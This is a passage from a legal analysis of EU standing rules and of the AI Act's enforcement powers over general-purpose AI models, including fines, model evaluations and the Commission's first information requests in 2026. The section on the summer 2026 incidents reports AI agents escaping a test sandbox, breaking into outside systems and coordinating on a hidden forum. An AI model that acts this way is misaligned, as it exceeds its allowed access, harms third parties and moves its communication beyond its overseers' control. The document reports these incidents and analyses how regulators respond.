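The Court answered the legal vacuum argument by saying that the decision to build the power stations could affect the claimants' EIA rights, whereas the decision to fund them could do so only indirectly. Greenpeace had already challenged the building permits in the Spanish courts, and the two local groups had appealed against the environmental declarations. The Court concluded that the national courts fully protected the claimants' EIA rights and could ask it for a preliminary ruling if necessary.

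This is a reasonable answer for the power stations. If a Spanish court annulled the permits, Unelco would lose its right to build, whatever the Commission had paid. But Greenpeace pointed out that the Spanish cases could not settle whether the Commission was entitled to pay. The Court acknowledged that the two sets of proceedings had different subjects, but thought it enough that both were based on the same rights.

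The Court's answer works only because Spanish authorities had taken decisions that a Spanish court could annul. The Court limited it to "the circumstances of the present case". With a systemic-risk AI model, there is no consent decision to challenge, so national courts could offer comparable protection only if the objector could sue the provider.

One might expect the EU courts to relax the *Plaumann* test when no adequate national case is possible. So far they have refused.

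### The 2009 exception and the climate families

Since the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in December 2009, claimants have not had to show individual concern to challenge a "regulatory act" that directly concerns them and needs no implementing measures. Regulatory acts are general rules that the EU adopts without a legislative procedure, such as many Commission regulations. Before then, a business might have had to break a directly applicable ban and defend itself in a national court to question the ban's validity.

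This exception would rarely help an outsider under the AI Act. A fine or a refusal to classify a model concerns one provider, so it is not a general rule. If the Commission raised the compute threshold for all models, that would be a general rule. But it would change the legal position of providers, so members of the public would probably still fail to show direct concern.

The exception also excludes legislation, as 36 people from farming and tourism families found when they challenged the EU's 2018 climate laws. They came from five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji. An association of young Sami from Sweden joined them. The laws aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, but the claimants wanted a cut of at least 50 to 60 per cent.

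Their case is known as *Carvalho*, after the first claimant, a Portuguese man. The claimants argued that climate change affected each of them differently, through drought, floods, melting snow or heatwaves, and infringed their individual rights to property, work and equal treatment. They also argued that it was paradoxical for nobody to have standing when an unlawful act had far-reaching consequences.

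The applicants lost in the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)* (2021). The Court held that differences in how climate change affects people do not single anyone out. It also held that alleging a breach of fundamental rights is not enough for standing, because almost any general measure affects somebody's fundamental rights and practically everyone could then sue. The Court said it could not set aside the treaty's express conditions, even to give people effective judicial protection.

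The worry about unlimited lawsuits is serious because EU laws affect around 450 million people. The argument from the treaty text is less convincing. The treaty requires "individual concern", but the Court itself devised the demanding definition of that phrase, in a judgment where it also said the rules on standing "must not be interpreted restrictively". The families had proposed a narrower change, under which a serious interference with a personal fundamental right would count as individual concern if no other adequate remedy existed.

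The Court also relied on the EU's "complete system" of remedies, in which people who cannot sue in the EU courts can use national courts instead. The families had replied that they would have to sue in every member state. They had also argued that challenging the Commission's implementing measures would be useless because the Commission had no power to lower the overall emissions limit. This second argument mattered a few years later in a case about those measures.

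### When the Commission has done nothing

Under Article 265 TFEU, a private claimant can bring an action for failure to act when an institution has not addressed a binding act to them. In *T. Port* (1996), the Court of Justice accepted that a claimant may also challenge the failure to adopt an act addressed to someone else, if that act would have concerned the claimant directly and individually. The *Plaumann* test therefore applies to these challenges too.

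Suppose a resident asks the AI Office to restrict a model that they think could help people make biological weapons. The restriction would be addressed to the provider. It would not concern the resident individually, because if it worked, it would make everyone else safer too. A lawsuit by the resident would therefore fail before the court considered how dangerous the model was.

Lord Bethell, a British politician who campaigned for cheaper air travel, faced this difficulty in 1982. He wanted the Commission to investigate the airlines' fares. The Court held that someone who asks an institution to investigate others may have an indirect interest, but is not in the legal position of a person to whom the institution must address a decision. Star Fruit, the banana trader that wanted the Commission to sue France, failed partly for a similar reason.

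Even a claimant with standing would struggle to show a duty to act if the law says only that the Commission may act. A clear refusal by the Commission would also end the case, and the claimant would then have to seek its annulment. The EU courts generally let someone challenge a refusal only if they could have challenged the measure they asked for, so the claimant would again have to meet the *Plaumann* test.

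### The Aarhus committee's criticism

After ClientEarth complained, the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee criticised the EU courts' approach in 2011 and found in 2017 that the EU was breaching the convention. The committee considered the *Plaumann* test too strict and did not think preliminary rulings made up for it. This contradicted the reasoning in *Greenpeace*, at least for disputes over EU measures.

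The committee's criticism has some force, because a group with no case in a national court cannot get a preliminary ruling at all.

The EU did not endorse the findings in 2017. It argued that the committee had not taken enough account of the EU's legal order, in which national courts share the work of judicial review. It also argued that the EU's political institutions could not tell its judges how to decide cases. The convention's members postponed their decision on the findings until 2021.

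*Environmental Justice in Times of Emergency* (2026) notes that the EU amended the Aarhus Regulation in 2021, following the committee's findings. The *Plaumann* test did not change, but the regulation offers environmental groups a way round it through internal review.

### Internal review of environmental decisions

A group first asks the EU institution that took a decision to review that decision for breaches of environmental law. If the institution refuses, its refusal is a decision addressed to the group, so the group can challenge the refusal in the General Court without showing individual concern.

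Until 2021, groups could request review only of decisions about individual cases, and the Commission rejected most requests. The amended regulation covers any non-legislative act that has legal and external effects and may breach environmental law. It also covers unlawful omissions. "Environmental law" means any EU legislation that contributes to the EU's environmental objectives, even if the legislation is mainly about something else.

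Dukarm reports in *The 'Aarhus Action for Annulment' or 'Climate Change Litigation Beyond Plaumann?'* that the Commission had received 127 requests by February 2026, 79 of them since the amendment. Pesticides were the most common subject, with 34 requests.

To apply, a group must have environmental protection as its primary stated objective and have existed for more than two years. Since April 2023 other members of the public have also been able to apply, through a lawyer or an eligible group. They must show either that the alleged breach directly affects their rights more than those of the general public, or that there is sufficient public interest and at least 4,000 people support the request. The supporters must come from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each.

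It is still unclear how much more harm someone must suffer than the general public to be eligible. Two Sami communities, Gabna and Talma, joined requests against the Commission's decision to give two Swedish mining projects priority status, saying the mines would damage their reindeer grazing land. Dukarm calls the Gabna case a textbook example of people who are directly affected, but the Commission considered only whether the lead environmental group was eligible.

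At this stage, the applicant must present facts or legal arguments that raise "serious doubts" about the institution's assessment, but it doesn't have to prove the breach. The General Court (2026) restated the "serious doubts" test in a case about climate targets.

That case began on 23 August 2023, when the Global Legal Action Network and Climate Action Network Europe requested a review of the annual emission limits the Commission had set for member states. They argued that the limits relied on inadequate reduction targets and a flawed impact assessment. The Commission refused in December, saying it had only done the arithmetic the legislation required, using targets that the European Parliament and the Council had already fixed.

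The General Court ruled against the groups on 2 September 2026, three years after their request. They had argued that they were challenging only the Commission's decision and had discussed the legislation to explain why that decision was unlawful. The court held that their criticisms were really about the targets in the legislation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Greenhouse gas emission allocations* (2026), the Commission could not change those targets, so the groups could not use a review of its decision to question them. The groups had a little over two months from receiving the judgment to appeal on points of law.

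The emission limits came from one of the laws that the families in *Carvalho* had tried to challenge. The judgment supports the families' warning that challenging the implementing measures would be useless. It may still be possible to challenge this kind of legislation through national courts, but environmental groups have not been able to challenge it directly in the EU courts.

Groups have also lost on narrower grounds. In March 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's refusal to review its decision to label some bioenergy investments as sustainable, as Reuters' *Court upholds EU Commission green finance label for bioenergy* (2026) reported. In 2025 the General Court held that an emergency Council regulation to speed up renewable energy projects counted as legislation, even though the Council had not used a legislative procedure, so groups could not request a review of it.

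The environmental group ClientEarth asked the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, to review its decision to finance a biomass power station in Spain. The bank refused to consider the request, and in 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed that the refusal was wrong. Like the Canary Islands case, this was a challenge to EU finance for a Spanish power station, but ClientEarth did not have to pass the *Plaumann* test. The judgment required the bank to consider the request but not to cancel the loan.

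The 2021 reform left out state aid, meaning public support for businesses. In 2017 the Court of Justice had refused to hear a German electricity supplier's challenge to the Commission's approval of aid for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in England. ClientEarth's *Case C-640/16 P, Greenpeace Energy v Commission, Judgment of 10 October 2017* (2017) criticised environmental groups' lack of access to the EU courts in such cases. The compliance committee later found a breach over state aid too.

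In 2025 the Commission introduced a separate review of some State aid decisions, which only environmental groups can request. It applies only to final decisions that follow a formal investigation. Dukarm reports that the first request, by the Dutch group Laka, failed because the Commission had approved the aid without a formal investigation.

Internal review would be of little use to most people concerned about AI. An environmental group might request review of a Commission decision under the AI Act, since environmental protection is among the Act's stated aims, but it would probably need an environmental argument, such as one about a model's energy use. An organisation devoted to AI safety would not qualify, because an applicant's primary objective must be environmental protection.

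### What competition complainants can demand

Complainants have a stronger position under EU competition law, but they cannot decide which cases the Commission pursues. The leading judgment is the Court of First Instance's *Automec Srl v Commission of the European Communities* (1992).

Automec had sold BMW cars in the Italian province of Treviso since 1960. BMW's Italian subsidiary let Automec's contract expire at the end of 1984 and later refused to supply the company. In January 1988 Automec complained to the Commission that BMW's distribution system broke EU competition rules.

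The Commission rejected the complaint in February 1990. It said the Italian courts were already dealing with the dispute, could judge whether BMW had broken EU law, and could award damages, which the Commission could not. An investigation would have been long and complex, and thousands of other cases were waiting.

The Court of First Instance accepted that the Commission could choose its priorities and could not be forced to investigate every complaint. But EU legislation gave complainants a right to know why the Commission intended to reject their complaint and to comment before it did so. The Commission had to examine carefully the facts and arguments they presented, then give concrete reasons for any rejection.

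The Commission had to weigh how serious the alleged breach was for the common market, how likely it was to prove the breach, and how much investigation that would take, rather than just refer generally to the public interest. If it told the complainant to use national courts, it also had to judge properly whether those courts could protect the complainant's rights.

The complainant could then ask the court to check the rejection for factual mistakes, errors of law, obvious errors of judgement and misuse of powers. Automec lost because the Commission had examined its complaint properly and was entitled to leave the dispute to the Italian courts.

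The Commission cannot avoid this check by rejecting a complaint informally. In a later case brought by two consumer organisations, the court held that a letter from Commission staff could be a rejection open to challenge, according to headnotes published by the legal database BAILII. Complainants can also challenge delay. In *Asia Motor France SA and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), a dispute over imports of Japanese cars, the Court of First Instance treated the Commission's failure to send the complainant a provisional reply as something the complainant could sue over.

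These rights require the Commission to explain its decision, though they do not guarantee an investigation or a fine. A court can also annul a rejection based on a serious mistake. Greenpeace did not reach that stage because the funding rules gave complainants no such rights.

In *Automec*, the court also said that a complainant could not demand a decision on whether a breach had occurred unless only the Commission could decide the subject. That exception could matter for AI because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so it could not simply send a complainant to a national regulator.

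But the exception applied to people who already had complainants' rights under competition law. The AI Act gives downstream providers, the companies whose AI systems include a general-purpose model, a right to complain. They could argue that the principles in *Automec* apply to them too. A resident or campaign group would have a much weaker argument.

### Joining a case on the Commission's side

An outsider who cannot bring a case may still be able to intervene in one. If an AI provider asked the General Court to annul a fine, an association could apply to intervene in support of the Commission, but it would have to show an interest in the result of the case. The courts have let associations intervene more readily than individuals, particularly when a case raises questions of principle that affect an association's members or its work.

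When Apple challenged obligations that the Commission had applied to it under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, the Free Software Foundation Europe obtained permission to intervene in support of the Commission. The foundation promotes software that anyone may use and modify, and it could give the judges the perspective of developers who wanted their products to work with Apple's devices.

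An intervener can only support or oppose what one of the main parties is asking for. If an AI provider challenged a €10 million fine, an intervening association could defend the fine, but could not ask the court to raise it to €50 million or order the model's withdrawal. If the provider dropped its case, the association could not continue it alone.

Intervention also depends on the main case being admissible. Climate Action Network Europe and two other organisations applied to support the families in *Carvalho*. The General Court suspended their applications while it considered whether the families had standing, then dismissed the case.

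A provider also has little reason to sue when the Commission takes no action against it, so associations that object to the inaction will usually have no case to join.

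## AI Office fines and the first information requests

Outsiders can rarely sue in the EU courts, so enforcement of the systemic-risk duties depends on how the Commission uses its own powers. The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, the month they took effect, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human input) broke into other organisations' computers during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic.

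### One enforcer for the whole EU

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of general-purpose AI model providers. National regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act, but they cannot fine a company for a poor systemic-risk assessment. They can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it.

The Commission must entrust these tasks to the AI Office, which is not an independent agency. According to Osborne Clarke, references to the AI Office in the amended Act count as references to the Commission. A fine from the AI Office is therefore a Commission decision.

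Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in making the Commission the only enforcer. Under the EU's data protection law, authorities in 27 countries share enforcement, and critics say some of them lack resources and apply the law inconsistently. But if the Commission does not act against a model provider, no other regulator can enforce these duties.

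### Documents and access to models

The Commission's mildest formal power is the information request under Article 91. It can ask for the documents providers must already keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 53 sets the duties of all general-purpose model providers, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

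If a provider's answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It can do this without first requesting information, which could save time in an emergency.

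Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an API (an interface that other software uses to communicate with the model) or by other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the details. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026 under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

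Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. It can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and to everything the provider's own employees can see. Companies often add filters to the public version to block dangerous requests, so evaluators who could use only that version would learn more about the filters than about what the model can do without them.

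The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work. Otherwise the provider could find out which dangers the evaluators were testing for and train the model to do well on the same tests next time.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object that an expert is unqualified or not independent. The rules do not automatically exclude everyone who has worked with an AI company. This is probably sensible because, according to Christoph, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

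### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply, so they work much like orders.

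The first item omits Article 55, which sets out the systemic-risk duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The Commission can therefore order a company to do this, or to publish a summary of its training data, without evaluating anything. It has no equally simple power to order compliance with Article 55.

Suppose a provider admits, in reply to an information request, that it keeps its model's weights on badly protected servers. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, but the first power does not cover that article. To use the second, the AI Office would need to evaluate the model, even though the problem lies in the servers. The provider's answers already prove the breach, so the Office could not easily justify the evaluation on the ground that they were insufficient. It would have to justify it as an investigation of a systemic risk.

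The third power has no such precondition. Article 93 requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission could in theory withdraw a model over a breach of Article 55 even if it could not order the provider to fix that breach. A provider would certainly call withdrawal disproportionate if better physical security for its servers would have been enough.

The omission may be deliberate. Lawmakers might have wanted evidence from an evaluation before the Commission interfered with a company's technical decisions about safety. It might also be a drafting mistake, like the reference to Article 54(2) in the recital on codes of practice. The Digital Omnibus did not change it, and the omission does not protect a provider from a fine for breaching Article 55.

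Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk uses this dialogue to offer commitments to mitigate a risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the commitments, the measures do not work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

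### Stopping a model before the investigation

The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a power that Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act do not mention. Before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The power applies to any infringement of the Act, including infringements of Article 55, so it could temporarily fill the gap in Article 93.

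Article 101(6) allows the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. However, a provider that had to cancel a release could argue that a ban goes well beyond a procedural arrangement, and that only the EU legislature could have created such a power. In reply, the Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the legislation at the time did not say so.

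### When the Commission can impose a fine

To fine a provider under Article 101, the Commission must find that it intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with an information request, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

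If an agent gets out of its test environment, the Commission therefore has to show that the provider breached a duty, at least carelessly, before it can fine the provider. Proof that the model caused harm is not enough. The provider could argue that nobody had foreseen how the agent would get out. That defence would be weaker if the same thing had already happened to the provider, or publicly to a competitor.

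These grounds do not expressly include breaking a binding commitment, because the provider offers a commitment and the Commission does not request it. The Commission could reopen the case and fine the provider for the original infringement, but it would then have to prove that infringement.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the documents on the Commission's file without redactions, but not the Commission's internal papers.

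The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends before the EU courts.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

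| Turnover in previous year | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million | 5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The maximum is therefore proportionately much heavier for small companies. For most other fines under the Act, Article 99 caps fines on small and medium-sized businesses at the lower of the two limits. Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up has to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

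Under the amended Article 101, a model provider that refuses to answer the Commission risks a fine of up to the full 3 per cent of turnover. Christoph writes that a lower maximum, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, applies to providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, but the article does not contain this limit. Article 99 has a similar one for false information given to national authorities.

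When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, seriousness and duration of the infringement. It must also take into account the provider's commitments, including those made in codes of practice. Signing the Code of Practice might therefore reduce a fine, even though it does not prove compliance.

Christoph estimates the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion. The limit of 3 per cent of turnover is lower than under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (6 per cent), or its data protection law (4 per cent). The limit also depends on the previous year's turnover, and AI companies can grow very quickly. If a provider's turnover rises from €20 billion to €60 billion, the maximum fine is still €600 million, or 1 per cent of its current turnover. A company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a release might decide to risk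 the fine. It would be less willing to risk having the model withdrawn, which could cost it all its European sales of the model.

### Stronger powers over AI systems than over models

The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible, under Article 75, for supervising certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots). With some exceptions, these are systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines.

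For these systems, Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office powers that the older rules on models lack. It can inspect a company's premises, recover the cost of its enforcement work when it finds a breach, and fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. It can also impose periodic penalties, which grow each day until the company complies. It must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties, and name the parties.

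A periodic penalty can reach 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, that comes to about €2.7 million a day. After 219 days the total would equal 3 per cent of annual turnover, the most the Commission can fine a large model provider in a single decision.

The Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalties on model providers. Article 101 lists factors for setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation sets time limits for both. But no provision on models grants the power to impose periodic penalties, and the EU courts require a clear legal basis for a penalty. The mention of them in Article 101 looks like a remnant of an earlier draft.

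The lack of a daily penalty could matter when a provider is slow to fix a problem. At Turów and Derrybrien, the amount owed grew with each day of delay, but an AI provider that has already paid a fine doesn't automatically owe more for further delay. The Commission could threaten a second fine for continuing the infringement, but imposing it would require a new decision, with new preliminary findings and at least another 21 days for the provider to reply.

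The AI Office could impose daily penalties on a company over a chatbot built on the company's own model. However, those penalties enforce the rules on AI systems, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks falls under the rules on models instead.

The rules on models also do not require the Commission to publish anything about a fine. Article 101 requires it only to inform the AI Board about fines "as appropriate". The Commission can still choose to publish a decision, and the implementing regulation seems to provide for this, because it lets the Commission ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential. But the Commission could also close a case against a model provider without telling the public why.

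### How a provider can challenge the Commission

A provider can ask the General Court to annul a fine, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount the Commission set. Increases are rare, but a provider with a weak case risks one by suing.

This jurisdiction covers only fines. If a provider contests an order to withdraw a model, the court can annul the order but cannot replace it with a milder one. A lawsuit also does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so the model would have to stay off the market during the case unless a judge granted interim relief. At Turów, by contrast, the mine kept operating and its opponents had to persuade a judge to stop it.

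### The incidents of summer 2026

The first requests followed a series of security failures at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from outside systems. More than 700 agents based on two of its models escaped and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a hidden forum.

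Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. MLex, a regulatory news service, also mentioned a hacking incident involving a Meta model.

Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. A provider could argue that this exclusion applies to an agent that escapes from a test of an unreleased model.

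The exclusion may not apply, for at least two reasons. First, it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a test that reaches another company's servers has arguably become one, even if nobody intended it. Second, it does not apply if the model was already on sale in the EU, in which case the provider also had to assess and mitigate the risks from the model's development. The outcome could therefore depend on which model was running and whether customers could already buy access to it.

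Providers have to report only "serious" incidents, which the Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes some files might not qualify. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the duty more broadly in November, telling Portuguese journalists that companies always have to report incidents. She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported theirs.

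### The first requests

Accounts differ on when the Commission sent the first requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August 2026, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and 29 August was a Saturday. Mätzler was also well placed to know the date, since he is a partner in a firm that represents AI providers before the AI Office.

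According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, specifically how providers protect their models, use independent outside evaluators, and monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen confirmed that they included leading developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that this was the first time the Commission had used its new powers.

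The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal compliance dialogues. If this is right, the widely reported figure of 30 mainly reflects missing documentation and is weak evidence of how many companies the Commission suspected of running dangerous models. In Mätzler's slightly different account, providers of systemic-risk models also received questions on Article 55.

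Mätzler also reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The title is a little puzzling because Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from requests by formal decision. The Act does so for AI systems, where a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer a formal decision. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not.

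On that wording, a model provider has to answer a request regardless of its title. A company that ignored the request could still argue that the title misled it, which might help it against a charge of negligence. The title could also matter in court, because courts can annul only binding acts, and the Commission might argue that a simple request is not binding. Neither argument has come up over the August requests, since Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied.

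### What followed

According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. The article also reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. These environments would make Article 92 easier to use.

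On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) five days later. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. These reports do not make clear whether the companies had received new questions or journalists had learned more about the August requests.

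The Commission certainly sent another round of requests on 6 November. DN reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Knowing which models were involved could help settle whether the exclusion for testing applies.

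Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked complete information. It had received incident reports but had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

Relying on self-reporting is a serious weakness because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. If it missed the incident because it failed to monitor its AI agents, it may have breached a different duty. Information requests are also a limited remedy, since the answers come from the same company. The AI Office would have to examine the model or the company's records to find incidents the company missed.

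As of 9 November the Commission was still analysing the replies to its August requests. Virkkunen told the journalists that information requests always come first but that the Commission could also open investigations. In a letter later that month, campaigners were still urging the Commission to move on from requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. This suggests that it had not yet taken those steps, but the evidence is indirect, and the Commission has no duty to announce proceedings against a model provider. No one could challenge a fine or withdrawal in court until the Commission had adopted a decision imposing it.

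### Dialogue or formal powers

The slow start fits the European Commission's plan to keep technical compliance dialogues as its first tool. The Commission said before August that it might use its formal powers where the dialogues were not sufficient. The copyright requests fit this plan too, because they went to companies that had stayed away from the dialogues.

The AI Office has good reasons to talk to providers before taking formal steps. Methods for testing advanced models change within months, and a provider's engineers can tell the Office things it might not think to ask about in a formal letter. A provider may also speak more openly when it does not expect each answer to become evidence. If it agrees to strengthen a safeguard next week, people are safer sooner than if the Commission spends two years proving an infringement.

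The same informality prevents outsiders from telling whether a dialogue led to a better safeguard. A provider that expects no consequence beyond another meeting also has less reason to make expensive changes.

Christoph argued in May 2026 that the AI Office should use its powers early, because providers would judge from its first months whether to take the Code of Practice seriously. He cited the Digital Services Act, whose duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It fined none of them in the first year, but Christoph thinks the proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously.

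The AI Office has followed part of this advice. It sent requests within about three weeks and did not limit them to companies already in the news. By early November, three months after its powers took effect, it was still exchanging questions and answers with companies. That is quick compared with Derrybrien, but AI companies release new models every few months, so the AI Office could easily still be investigating a model after its provider has replaced it.

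In November three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called for stronger enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they wrote that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, and asked the EU to build its own capacity to check providers' claims, for example about the computing power they use and their evaluation results.

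### Staff and political pressure

Checking those claims takes specialised staff. Christoph described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and the AI Office as much less well staffed for its task than the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. He cited a report by Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its support for a larger office is unsurprising, but Christoph's general point about staffing is hard to dismiss. The Digital Omnibus has since added the supervision of AI systems to the AI Office's work.

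Mätzler reports that the AI Office has taken on a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Outside experts can do some evaluations, but permanent staff still have to decide what to test, judge whether the experts did it properly, and defend the conclusions against a provider that can afford excellent lawyers. If the Office has too few people for this, it may prefer dialogue simply because it takes less work.

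Most of the companies the Commission has to confront are American, and the US government has opposed EU penalties on American technology firms. In September 2025 President Donald Trump threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. The Commission both decides on AI fines and negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so it has to consider such threats in a way that a court or an independent regulator would not.

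The Commission has imposed fines despite American pressure. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. US officials are also divided, and Virkkunen noted in November that several states were conducting their own investigations into the AI incidents.

The EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A large fine on an American AI company could make the US government less willing to negotiate one. But if the Commission hesitated to enforce its own AI rules, it would have trouble persuading other governments to adopt similar ones.

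## Who can complain to the AI Office about a systemic-risk model

The Commission learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press, so it has good reason to want information from outsiders. But the AI Act gives few outsiders a formal way to complain about a model.

A hypothetical association of biologists studies whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. A company releases a systemic-risk model in the EU, and the association believes the company never properly evaluated this risk. If it is right, the company has breached Article 55. The association wants the AI Office to investigate and could try six channels.

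| Channel | Who may use it | Evidence the association could offer | Must the AI Office answer? | Can the association challenge a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint (Article 85) | Anyone, but only about AI systems | Tests of the company's chatbot | Only if the complaint is outside its remit | Probably not |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89(2)) | Anyone who provides an AI system built on a model | Tests of the model, published documents | Only if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit | Uncertain |
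| Expert alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Research it sends to the panel | No | No |
| National request (Article 88(2)) | National market surveillance authorities | A complaint to the authority about a related AI system | The Act sets no duty or deadline | Perhaps in a national court, if the authority does nothing |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | None of its own, but an insider might have documents | Yes, normally within three months | Probably not |
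| European Ombudsman | EU citizens, residents and organisations based in the EU | Its letters to the Commission and any replies | The Commission answers the Ombudsman's questions | No, and her findings are not binding |

### What the association could prove

The association could test the model itself and read whatever the company has published. If the model gives detailed help with a dangerous experiment, that suggests poor safeguards, but it does not show which tests the company ran before release. The best evidence of those tests is the model report, which the company sends to the AI Office in confidence.

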